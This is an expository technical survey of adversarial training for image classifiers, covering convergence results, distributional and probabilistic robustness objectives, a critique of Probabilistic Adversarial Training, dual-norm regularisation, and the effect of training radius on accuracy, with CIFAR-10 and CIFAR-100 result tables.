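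Convergence is easiest to prove when the loss is convex in $\theta$, as it is for logistic regression. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the adversarial risk is too. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that training on worst-case examples is then subgradient descent, a standard method for convex functions with kinks. For a gradient $g$ at a maximiser and a minimiser $\theta^*$ of the risk, convexity gives

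$$g^\top(\theta-\theta^*)\ \ge\ \phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^*)$$

The right-hand side is positive until training reaches a minimum. A small enough step along $-g$ therefore brings $\theta$ closer to $\theta^*$, even if it temporarily raises the loss. Steps of a fixed size may keep jumping around the minimum, so the steps generally have to shrink for training to converge exactly.

Neural networks don't have this convexity, so proofs about them need other assumptions. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* gives a convergence theorem whose assumptions include gradients that change smoothly and have bounded variance across batches. Mianjy and Arora describe two earlier results for very wide networks. In 2019, Gao and colleagues required smooth activations and a width exponential in the number of inputs. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reduced the required width to polynomial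 and allowed ReLU. Both groups proved that training reaches a low loss against whatever attack it uses, but not that the attack finds near-optimal perturbations.

Mianjy and Arora analyse the attack as well. Their networks have two layers and can have any width, but only the first layer's weights change in training. They use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The main assumption is that a straight boundary separates the two classes with a margin $\gamma$ larger than the $\ell_2$ radius $\varepsilon$. To reach a robust error of order $\eta$, the number of training steps grows roughly as

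$$\frac{1}{(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2\,\eta^2}$$

With $\gamma=1$, raising the radius from 0.5 to 0.9 increases this by a factor of 25. The result covers all errors for linear models, but for other models it covers only errors that an attacker can cause with some minimum confidence. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that data this simple doesn't need a neural network.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, predicts the whole course of training. The analysis covers models that depend on the input through one weighted sum $\theta^\top x$, including linear and logistic regression. The data come from one or two Gaussian clusters, and training uses each example once. As the input dimension grows, the random training curve approaches a smooth curve described by a system of differential equations.

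These models allow an exact inner maximisation. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of radius $\varepsilon$ can shift the weighted sum by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, so in linear regression the worst-case loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(|\theta^\top x-y|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\big)^2$$

Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the objective except at points such as $\theta=0$, where the norm is not differentiable. Sabelli starts training at a nonzero $\theta$ and follows the training only until it first reaches a point where the theorem does not apply.

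Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees that training moves steadily closer to the adversarial minimiser in this regression problem with a single cluster. Ordinary regression without noise does allow such a rate. From the formula, the likely reason is that updates vanish at the noiseless solution, where every prediction is exact. An adversary adds an error of $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ to every example, so individual updates stay large even at the minimiser, unless $\theta$ is zero.

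Up to constant factors, the risk evolves as it would in ordinary regression with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty on large weights. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, which adds a fixed penalty on $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the usual squared error. The learning rate affects the size of that penalty, so two runs with the same perturbation set but different learning rates can produce different models.

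## Should the adversary be the worst point in the set or a distribution over it?

PGD-AT looks for a single worst perturbation of each example. An adversary could instead choose a probability distribution $p$ over $S$ and draw the perturbation from it. Against a fixed model, this gains the adversary nothing:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

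The adversary's best distribution puts all its probability on a worst point. This is the earlier equivalence between the expected supremum and ∞-Wasserstein robustness, applied to a single example.

A distribution over $S$ matters only if something else in the objective changes. Researchers have rewarded the adversary for spreading probability over $S$, penalised it for how far it moves the input, let the defender randomise too, and replaced the maximum loss over $S$ with a less extreme statistic.

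Suppose the loss is 1 on 1% of $S$ and 0 on the rest. The maximum loss over $S$ is then 1, and the mean is 0.01.

### Rewarding the adversary for spreading out

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, add an entropy term to the inner problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\}$$

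The entropy $H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p]$ is larger for more spread-out distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the spread is worth. If the adversary may use any density on $S$, the best one is proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. Substituting it back gives, up to a constant that doesn't depend on $\theta$, a soft maximum of the loss:

$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[e^{tL(\theta,x+\delta,y)}\big],\qquad t=\frac1\lambda$$

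where $r$ is the uniform distribution on $S$. The soft maximum is close to the mean when $t$ is small and approaches the maximum as $t$ grows. In the 1% case with $\lambda=0.1$, the adversary puts 99.6% of its probability on the bad region, and the soft maximum is 0.54. With $\lambda=1$ it puts only 2.7% there, and the soft maximum is 0.017.

Dong and colleagues approximate the best density by learning, for each image, the mean and spread of a Gaussian for every pixel, then squashing the draws into the $\ell_\infty$ ball. This takes seven gradient steps with five random draws each, so it is about five times slower than seven-step PGD-AT. Two faster versions train a second network to output the perturbations.

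On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the slow version classified 50.56% of test images correctly under all of the paper's attacks, compared with 48.26% for PGD-AT. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same. The gain was smaller against a better baseline. With the early stopping and weight decay of Rice, Wong and Kolter, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 55.01% for the distributional method and 54.20% for PGD-AT.

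Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied training examples and argue that PGD's restarts end up close together. Their measurements support the first claim better than the second. The average $\ell_2$ distance between two perturbed versions of an image was 1.95 for their method and 1.56 for PGD. But two uniformly random points in the perturbation ball are about 1.42 apart, so PGD's end points are not close together, which fits what Mądry and colleagues found.

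Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, also draw training examples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to the original, and report robust accuracy competitive with or better than that of several other methods. Both groups test their networks with attacks that search for the worst case. They use the distribution as a better way to train for that case, so their results give no reason to care about the average case.

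### Charging for distance

A second change removes the hard limit on the perturbation and makes the adversary pay for distance. Sinha and colleagues proposed adversarial training of this kind in 2018. With a squared $\ell_2$ cost, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-c\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2\big\}\Big]$$

where a larger $c$ means a weaker adversary. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, start from an adversary who may shift the whole data distribution by a limited Wasserstein distance of order 2, and replace the limit with a penalty. The problem then splits into a separate search for each example, as in PGD-AT.

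In the earlier example with data points 0 and 3 and loss $(x-\theta)^2$, at $\theta=0$ and $c=4$ the adversary leaves the first point at 0 and moves the second to 4, beyond which the penalty would grow faster than the loss. A norm ball of radius 1 also sends 3 to 4, but it moves 0 as well, since movement inside the ball carries no penalty. If $c$ is 1 or less, the gain from moving the point at 3 always exceeds the penalty, and the adversary moves it infinitely far.

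When $c$ is large enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss, the penalty gives the inner problem a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the global maximum. Because the maximiser is unique, Danskin's theorem also gives a proper gradient. PGD in a norm ball has neither guarantee for a neural network.

A large $c$ allows only small perturbations, as Cheng and colleagues point out. There is also no single radius that applies to every example, so a low penalised loss doesn't directly show how the model handles all perturbations of size $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm updates the model and the perturbed points together. It also handles small values of $c$, but for those it is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where the gradients vanish, and this need not be the worst case.

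### Letting the defender randomise

Randomness helps the adversary when it needs to stop the defender from predicting its choice of perturbation. Suppose one classifier fails only under perturbation A of an image, and another fails only under perturbation B. An adversary who knows which classifier is in use always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier and the adversary can't see the result, either perturbation succeeds half the time.

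The objective for a randomised classifier with parameters drawn from a distribution $\nu$ is

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\Big]$$

For a known $\nu$, the attacker still gains nothing by randomising. But if the attacker always used A, the defender could switch to the second classifier and never fail. If the attacker also tosses a coin, the defender fails half the time whichever classifier it uses. The two coin tosses form a mixed Nash equilibrium, an equilibrium in random strategies. Meunier and colleagues studied such equilibria for adversarial examples in 2021.

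The benefit of randomising the classifier disappears if the attacker can see which one is drawn, and it also depends on which classifiers are available. The defender in the example would do better with one classifier that is correct under both perturbations. Pydi and Jog prove that, for two classes under the 0-1 loss, the game has an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier if the defender may choose any decision region, so randomising the classifier adds nothing in that case. The attacker in their game chooses a whole perturbed data distribution, so it may still map one input to several perturbed points.

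*On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023) uses distributions on both sides and adds a penalty on distance. In its main example, $\nu$ describes the neurons of a very wide two-layer network. The classifier itself isn't random, because the neurons' combined output makes the prediction.

Their algorithm keeps several weighted copies of each training example. It moves the copies to increase the loss minus the cost of moving, and shifts weight to the copies where this difference is largest. It also moves and reweights the neurons, but to lower the loss. With enough copies and neurons, and under regularity conditions, the algorithm approaches a near-equilibrium. One condition is that the gradients change smoothly with the input, which isn't true of ordinary ReLU networks.

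### Between the mean and the maximum

The remaining objectives keep $S$ but replace the maximum with another summary of the losses. They all require a noise distribution $r$ over $S$, usually uniform, because "most perturbations" is undefined without one.

In 2021, Rice and colleagues proposed taking a power mean of the loss over the perturbations. Its order $q$ ranges from 1, which gives the mean, to infinity, which gives the maximum if the loss is continuous. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead ignores the fraction $\tau$ of perturbations with the highest loss and takes the highest loss among the rest. With the 0-1 loss, an image counts as a failure only if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the perturbations cause an error.

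That cut-off is hard to optimise, so they train on an upper bound, the mean loss over the worst fraction $\tau$. Financial risk managers call this mean the conditional value at risk.

| Objective | Formula for one example | Value in the 1% case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_r[L]$ | 0.01 |
| Soft maximum, $t=10$ | $\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_r[e^{tL}]$ | 0.54 |
| Power mean, $q=10$ | $\big(\mathbb{E}_r[L^q]\big)^{1/q}$ | 0.63 |
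| Maximum after ignoring 5% | $\min\{u:\Pr_r(L>u)\le\tau\}$ | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | $\min_\alpha\big\{\alpha+\frac1\tau\mathbb{E}_r[\max(L-\alpha,0)]\big\}$ | 0.2 |
| Maximum | $\max_{\delta\in S}L$ | 1 |

The power mean of order 10 is $0.01^{1/10}\approx0.63$, but it is hard to estimate from random draws. If only one perturbation in a billion had a loss of 1, the power mean would still be about 0.13, but a hundred draws would almost certainly all have a loss of 0. Sampling methods that target high-loss regions can help, but they take more computation.

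Robey and colleagues use plain random draws. For each image, their algorithm draws perturbations, adjusts the threshold $\alpha$ by gradient descent, and trains on the losses that exceed it. The search over $\alpha$ is convex whatever the network, and it needs no gradients with respect to the input. They tested the alternatives on CIFAR-10 in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD attack | Images right under at least 99% of noise |
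|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Soft maximum | 93.19% | 8.93% | 76.46% |
| Power mean | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| Mean of the worst fraction | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| PGD-AT | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |

Their method keeps almost all of the accuracy of ordinary training and does best on the noise test, but it offers no useful protection against PGD. On the noise test, it beats the strongest baseline, an adversarial training method not shown in the table, by 5.65 points, slightly less than the "more than six" they claim.

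A network can withstand 99% of the perturbations in an $\ell_2$ ball yet fail against almost all attacks, because a random perturbation in high dimensions is spread across many directions. It therefore moves the input very little in the one direction that matters to a linear classifier. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 99% of perturbations in the ball move the input less than $0.042\varepsilon$ towards the decision boundary, and all but one in a million move it less than about $0.086\varepsilon$. An attacker can choose a perturbation that moves it the full $\varepsilon$.

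Robey and colleagues prove a version of this for two Gaussian clusters. The extra error from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions for any fixed $\tau$ above zero, but doesn't shrink at $\tau=0$. At least for a linear classifier, the extra error vanishes because the requirement itself becomes trivial, though they present the result as an escape from the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

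### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, claim a closer link between the two kinds of robustness. Their method, PAT, aims at robustness to random noise, and they argue that its objective recovers adversarial training up to a scaling factor. The argument uses three distributions over altered images $x'$:

- The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}\propto e^{-c_1\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2}$ is Gaussian noise around the original.
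- The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}=e^{c_2L(x')}/Z_{\text{vic}}$ favours images with a high loss. The constant $Z_{\text{vic}}$ makes its probabilities add up to one.
- The adversarial distribution $p_{\text{adv}}$ is proportional to the product of the other two, so it favours high-loss images near the original.

The idea is to make adversarial examples rare by pushing the first two distributions apart. The measure of separation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mean of $\log(p_{\text{dis}}/p_{\text{vic}})$ under $p_{\text{dis}}$. Let $\ell_*$ be the lowest loss at which the classifier makes an error. The main theorem is then

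$$\Pr_{p_{\text{dis}}}(\text{error})\ \le\ \frac{\log Z_{\text{vic}}-H(p_{\text{dis}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{vic}})}{c_2\,\ell_*}$$

Writing out the KL term gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{vic}})=-H(p_{\text{dis}})+\log Z_{\text{vic}}-c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[L]$$

Substituting this into the theorem cancels the entropy, $Z_{\text{vic}}$ and $c_2$:

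$$\Pr_{p_{\text{dis}}}(\text{error})\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[L]}{\ell_*}$$

This is Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative quantity with mean $m$ reaches $a$ with probability at most $m/a$. For cross-entropy, $\ell_*$ is at least 0.69, as in the earlier bound on the adversarial risk, so if the mean loss under noise is 0.069, at most 10% of noise draws cause an error.

The bound is correct, but it does not depend on the victim distribution. Maximising the KL-based objective means minimising the mean loss under Gaussian noise, which is ordinary training with noisy images. Zhang and colleagues derive the same identity in an appendix.

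### Does it recover adversarial training?

Zhang and colleagues use adversarial examples only to estimate that mean. They draw images from $p_{\text{adv}}$, which oversamples high-loss images by a factor of $e^{c_2L}$, and weight each one by $e^{-c_2L}$ to correct for this.

In the 1% case, if $r$ is the noise distribution and $e^{c_2}=99$, the adversarial distribution puts half its probability on the bad region, and the unweighted mean loss is 0.5. Giving points with loss 0 a weight of 1 and points with loss 1 a weight of 1/99 brings the mean back to 0.01. The "scaling factor" that separates PAT's objective from adversarial training therefore accounts for the whole difference between noise training and adversarial training.

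The comparison with PGD is also loose. Zhang and colleagues view PGD with random restarts as sampling from an implicit adversarial distribution. PGD's end points follow some distribution, but it need not be proportional to $e^{c_2L}$ times a Gaussian. How often PGD ends at a peak depends on how many starting points lead there. In the earlier example, PGD reached the higher of two peaks from only 30% of its starts, although a distribution weighted towards high losses would normally give that peak more probability than the lower one.

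In the algorithm they run, Zhang and colleagues replace the theory's $c_2=0.42$ in the weights with 0.001, because full weighting across a batch would nearly remove the hardest images from training. An image with a loss of 5 then gets 99.5% of the weight of an image with a loss of 0, so the images are weighted almost equally. The appendix shows that the objective becomes roughly a soft maximum with $t=0.42$ if the sampling is exact.

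The sampling is far from exact. It uses Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step so that the points eventually follow a chosen distribution. At the step size of 0.3, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 per pixel, but the experiments use 0.001. With so little noise, the search is nearly plain gradient ascent on the loss minus a penalty for distance. PAT as implemented therefore looks more like the penalised worst-case training of Sinha and colleagues than like noise training.

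### The experiments with PAT

The results are consistent with that interpretation. Zhang and colleagues compare PAT with PGD-AT at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, using ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2. For the noise tests, they draw 100 perturbations per image at scales of 0.1 to 0.2, several times the training radius.

| Data and network | Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.2 |
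|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| | PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PGD-AT | 76.49% | 46.54% | 95.59% | 79.98% |
| | PAT | 78.26% | 31.94% | 95.98% | 82.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 54.50% | 22.48% | 89.27% | 46.90% |
| | PAT | 53.54% | 17.50% | 90.77% | 59.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD-AT | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% |
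| | PAT | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% |

PAT beats PGD-AT on every noise test, and its gains are clearest at the largest scale. At that scale, it leads the best of the other training methods by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Most of the accuracies under noise in the table are higher than the same network's accuracy on unaltered images, which Zhang and colleagues don't explain. They may have counted only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

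In exchange, accuracy under PGD falls by 13 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on CIFAR-100, which Zhang and colleagues call a "nominal" decrease. Part of the drop may come from the penalty, since PAT never trains with the radius that the attack uses. PAT also has little advantage on unaltered images. With ResNet-18, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is about 11 points below that of ordinary training.

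Zhang and colleagues also credit the weights with part of the gain. Removing them from PAT lowered the last CIFAR-100 figure from 67.12% to 63.98%, but made no difference with ResNet-18 on the same data. Adding them to one-step FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2 raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.63%.

Weights that differ by half a percent are unlikely to have caused such a jump. It looks more like the result of catastrophic overfitting in only one of the two runs. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, so it's hard to tell whether the smaller gains are due to chance.

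### Attackers and random faults

The choice between the maximum and an average depends mainly on where perturbations come from. An attacker who can compute gradients will find the points in $S$ where the network fails, even if they make up only 1% of its volume. Robey and colleagues trained a network for the average, and on 88.55% of images it was correct under at least 99% of the noise, but PGD still reduced its accuracy to 0.71%.

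If a model is allowed to fail on a small fraction of perturbations, an attacker can exploit those failures even without gradients. When 1% of perturbations cause an error, 459 random tries have a 99% chance of finding at least one. A tolerance of 1% is therefore reasonable only when nobody can try repeatedly and keep the successes.

When perturbations come from sensor noise or transmission errors rather than an attacker, what matters is how often they cause a misclassification. Training against the maximum then gives up accuracy to prevent events that may never happen. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Robey and colleagues, PGD-AT was 9.4 points less accurate on unaltered images than training on the mean loss over the worst fraction of perturbations, and 6.2 points worse on the noise test. They also construct learning problems in which robustness to most perturbations needs far fewer examples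 than robustness to all of them.

PGD-AT nevertheless protects well against noise. In the same experiment, its noise score was 97.6% of its accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 94.4% for the method trained on noise and 83.9% for ordinary training. Noise rarely makes PGD-AT misclassify an image it would otherwise get right, so its lower score on the noise test comes from its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

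On MNIST, average-case training scored at most 0.2 percentage points higher than PGD-AT on unaltered digits and the noise test, but it gave up most of the protection against PGD attacks. PGD-AT got 99.16% of unaltered digits right and passed the noise test on 98.34%, while the average-case method scored 99.32% and 98.54%. Under PGD attack, PGD-AT scored 94.45% and the average-case method 26.03%.

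## What do the norm and the radius do to the trained model?

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution in every norm. The solution shows which weights each ball penalises and is a rough guide to what happens in deep networks.

### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

As in the logistic regression example, a perturbation changes the margin $m=y(w^\top x+b)$ by $y\,w^\top\delta$, and the prediction is wrong when the margin is negative. A norm ball that contains $\delta$ also contains $-\delta$, so whatever the label, the adversary can lower the margin by the largest value of $w^\top\delta$ in the ball. Writing $\delta=\varepsilon u$ gives

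$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} w^\top\delta=\varepsilon\max_{\lVert u\rVert\le1}w^\top u=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$$

The maximum over $u$ is the dual norm of $w$, written $\lVert w\rVert_*$. The worst-case margin is therefore $m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$.

Each ball has its own dual norm:

- In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, every $|u_i|$ is at most 1, so $w_iu_i$ is at most $|w_i|$. Setting each $u_i$ to the sign of $w_i$ reaches all of these limits at once, so the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm.
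- In the $\ell_2$ ball, the product is largest when $u$ points in the same direction as $w$. The dual norm is the $\ell_2$ norm again.
- In the $\ell_1$ ball, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on the largest weight. The dual norm is the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

In general, the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p+1/q=1$.

For example, let $w=(3,-4,0)$, with label 1, margin 2 and $\varepsilon=0.3$.

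| Ball | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst perturbation | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) | 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{9+16}$ = 5 | (−0.18, 0.24, 0) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | 4 | (0, 0.3, 0) | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 |

At the same radius, only the $\ell_\infty$ adversary causes an error. Each adversary reaches the decision boundary at a radius equal to the margin divided by the dual norm, which is 0.29 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 for $\ell_2$ and 0.5 for $\ell_1$.

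### Why the norm acts as a regulariser

A regulariser is a term that discourages some models during training, usually those with large weights. Adversarial training of a linear classifier has this effect because the loss depends on $m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. For a fixed margin $m$, the loss falls when the dual norm $\lVert w\rVert_*$ shrinks. The radius $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the norm determines which weights it affects.

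Suppose classifier A puts a weight of 1 on a single input value, and classifier B puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 values. Both have a margin of 1 on some example. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, their worst-case margins are:

| | $\ell_\infty$ ball | $\ell_2$ ball | $\ell_1$ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one large weight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B, 100 small weights | −1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Training in the $\ell_\infty$ ball favours classifiers that rely on a few strong features, and training in the $\ell_1$ ball favours classifiers that spread their weights over many features. Training in the $\ell_2$ ball favours neither.

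Here the penalty is inside the loss, so it weakens as the margins grow, unlike an ordinary weight penalty, whose strength doesn't depend on how well the classifier is doing. With logistic loss, an example pushes the dual norm down with a force of $0.73\varepsilon$ when its worst-case margin is −1, but only $0.007\varepsilon$ when that margin is 5.

For a deep network and a small enough radius, the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input plays the part of the weights:

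$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_*$$

Under this approximation, $\ell_\infty$ training penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and $\ell_2$ training penalises the gradient's length. The approximation fails at radii where the loss curves noticeably inside the ball, and one-step training also becomes unreliable at these radii.

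### Comparing the balls on CIFAR-10

The balls have very different shapes in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The table compares the usual radii, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Ball | Largest change to one value | Largest $\ell_2$ length | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| $\ell_1$, radius 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

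Neither the $\ell_\infty$ ball nor the $\ell_2$ ball contains the other. A corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball changes every value by 8/255, so its $\ell_2$ length is $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. An $\ell_2$ perturbation can put its whole length on one value, changing it by about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Roughly four in five random points in the $\ell_2$ ball change at least one value by more than 8/255.

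Which adversary is strongest depends on the model. In the order of the table, the three balls can shift the score of a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 1 by 96.4, 27.7 and 12. They can shift the score of a classifier with a single weight of size 1 by 0.03, 0.5 and 1, which reverses their ranking.

The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 appears to be harder for trained image classifiers than the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5. In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same large network design for each. The $\ell_2$ model reached 86.06% robust accuracy against $\ell_2$ perturbations and 97.00% accuracy on unaltered images. The $\ell_\infty$ model reached 74.97% against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and 95.76% on unaltered images.

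### When a perturbation changes the true label

The min-max objective treats $y$ as the correct label for every image in $S(x)$, which limits how large the radius can be. If two images with different labels are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the image halfway between them is in both perturbation sets, and no classifier can give it both labels.

The grey-square attack that Mądry and colleagues described is the extreme case. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, every perturbation set contains the same grey image. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy then can't exceed 10%, which a classifier can reach by always predicting the same class.

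The correct label can change at much smaller radii, and a model trained to ignore such changes is too insensitive. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the class people saw but stayed within the range where the models were robust, in some cases provably. The models kept their original answers, which were now wrong. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this kind of error more common.

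On CIFAR-10, even the standard radius of 8/255 is large enough to change some labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network with AutoAttack and collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the network misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the altered images.

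An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those 727, the altered image showed an object of the wrong class clearly enough that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

The people averaged about 64% on the altered images. If they had got all 7,371 other images right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid images raises their accuracy to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

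This was a small study, and the people classifying the images knew what the research was about. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny and sometimes hard to recognize even unaltered. The attack searched for images that fool the network, so the 90% doesn't measure how robust people are. An attack aimed at people would presumably lower that figure.

The figure of 727 may well undercount the test images that have a label-changing perturbation within 8/255, because AutoAttack doesn't search for such perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images. The network then has to learn, for example, to label a picture "horse" when it no longer shows one.

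### Training at one radius and testing at another

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at radii they had not trained with. Accuracy was equal or higher at smaller radii. This must hold if the attack works properly, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training radius of 0.3.

The same networks were also tested with $\ell_2$ attacks. The MNIST network still had quite good accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse a person. This result may overstate the network's robustness, because it relies on PGD alone, and later gradient-free attacks found errors in this network that PGD had missed.

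Changing the training radius is more informative. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with plain PGD-AT at $\ell_\infty$ radii up to 12/255 and attacked each one at many radii with 20-step PGD. These are the accuracies of their ResNet-18 networks:

| Attack radius | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
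|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.85% | 79.08% | 76.69% | 71.01% |
| 4/255 | 56.39% | 65.46% | 68.50% | 65.20% |
| 6/255 | 35.31% | 50.31% | 58.60% | 58.97% |
| 8/255 | 19.37% | 36.20% | 48.77% | 52.53% |
| 12/255 | 4.28% | 15.48% | 31.17% | 39.27% |

The best training radius was larger than the attack radius. Of the radii tested, 4/255 was best against attacks of 2/255, and 8/255 was best against attacks of 4/255. A likely reason is that robustness carries over imperfectly from training images to new ones, so a network needs a safety margin. But too large a radius did harm. Against attacks of 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 was about eight points worse than the one trained at 4/255.

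Sridhar and colleagues recommend raising the training radius until validation error starts to rise. The advice seems sensible, though the evidence for it comes from a single attack. For the usual attack radius of 8/255, following it would mean training at a larger radius than most papers do, and the table shows a gain of almost four points.

The paper describes the networks' accuracies on unaltered images as similar, at around 85%, but the figure for the network trained at the largest radius, 12/255, is probably closer to 77%. In the table, that network's accuracy falls by about six points for each extra 2/255 of attack, and extending this trend back to no attack gives the lower estimate. The same network averaged 69.37% on images with common corruptions such as blur, compared with 81.97% for the one trained at 2/255.

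At very large radii, PGD-AT learns little. Lin reports that ten-step PGD training reaches AutoAttack accuracies of 46.95% at a radius of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% that a classifier scores by giving every image the same label.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel (2026) measured this gap in *VanillaBench* by comparing each of 184 published robust networks with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design.

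| Data and perturbation set | Robust networks | Average loss of accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 96 | 7.59 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because there was no figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 13.96 points and the others change by at most about half a point. The averages also mix networks from 2018 with much better ones from 2024, and the networks were trained on different amounts of data. The averages describe the published record well, but they can't isolate the effect of the perturbation set.

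Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label (1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of 100 weak features is the label times 0.3 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

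| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

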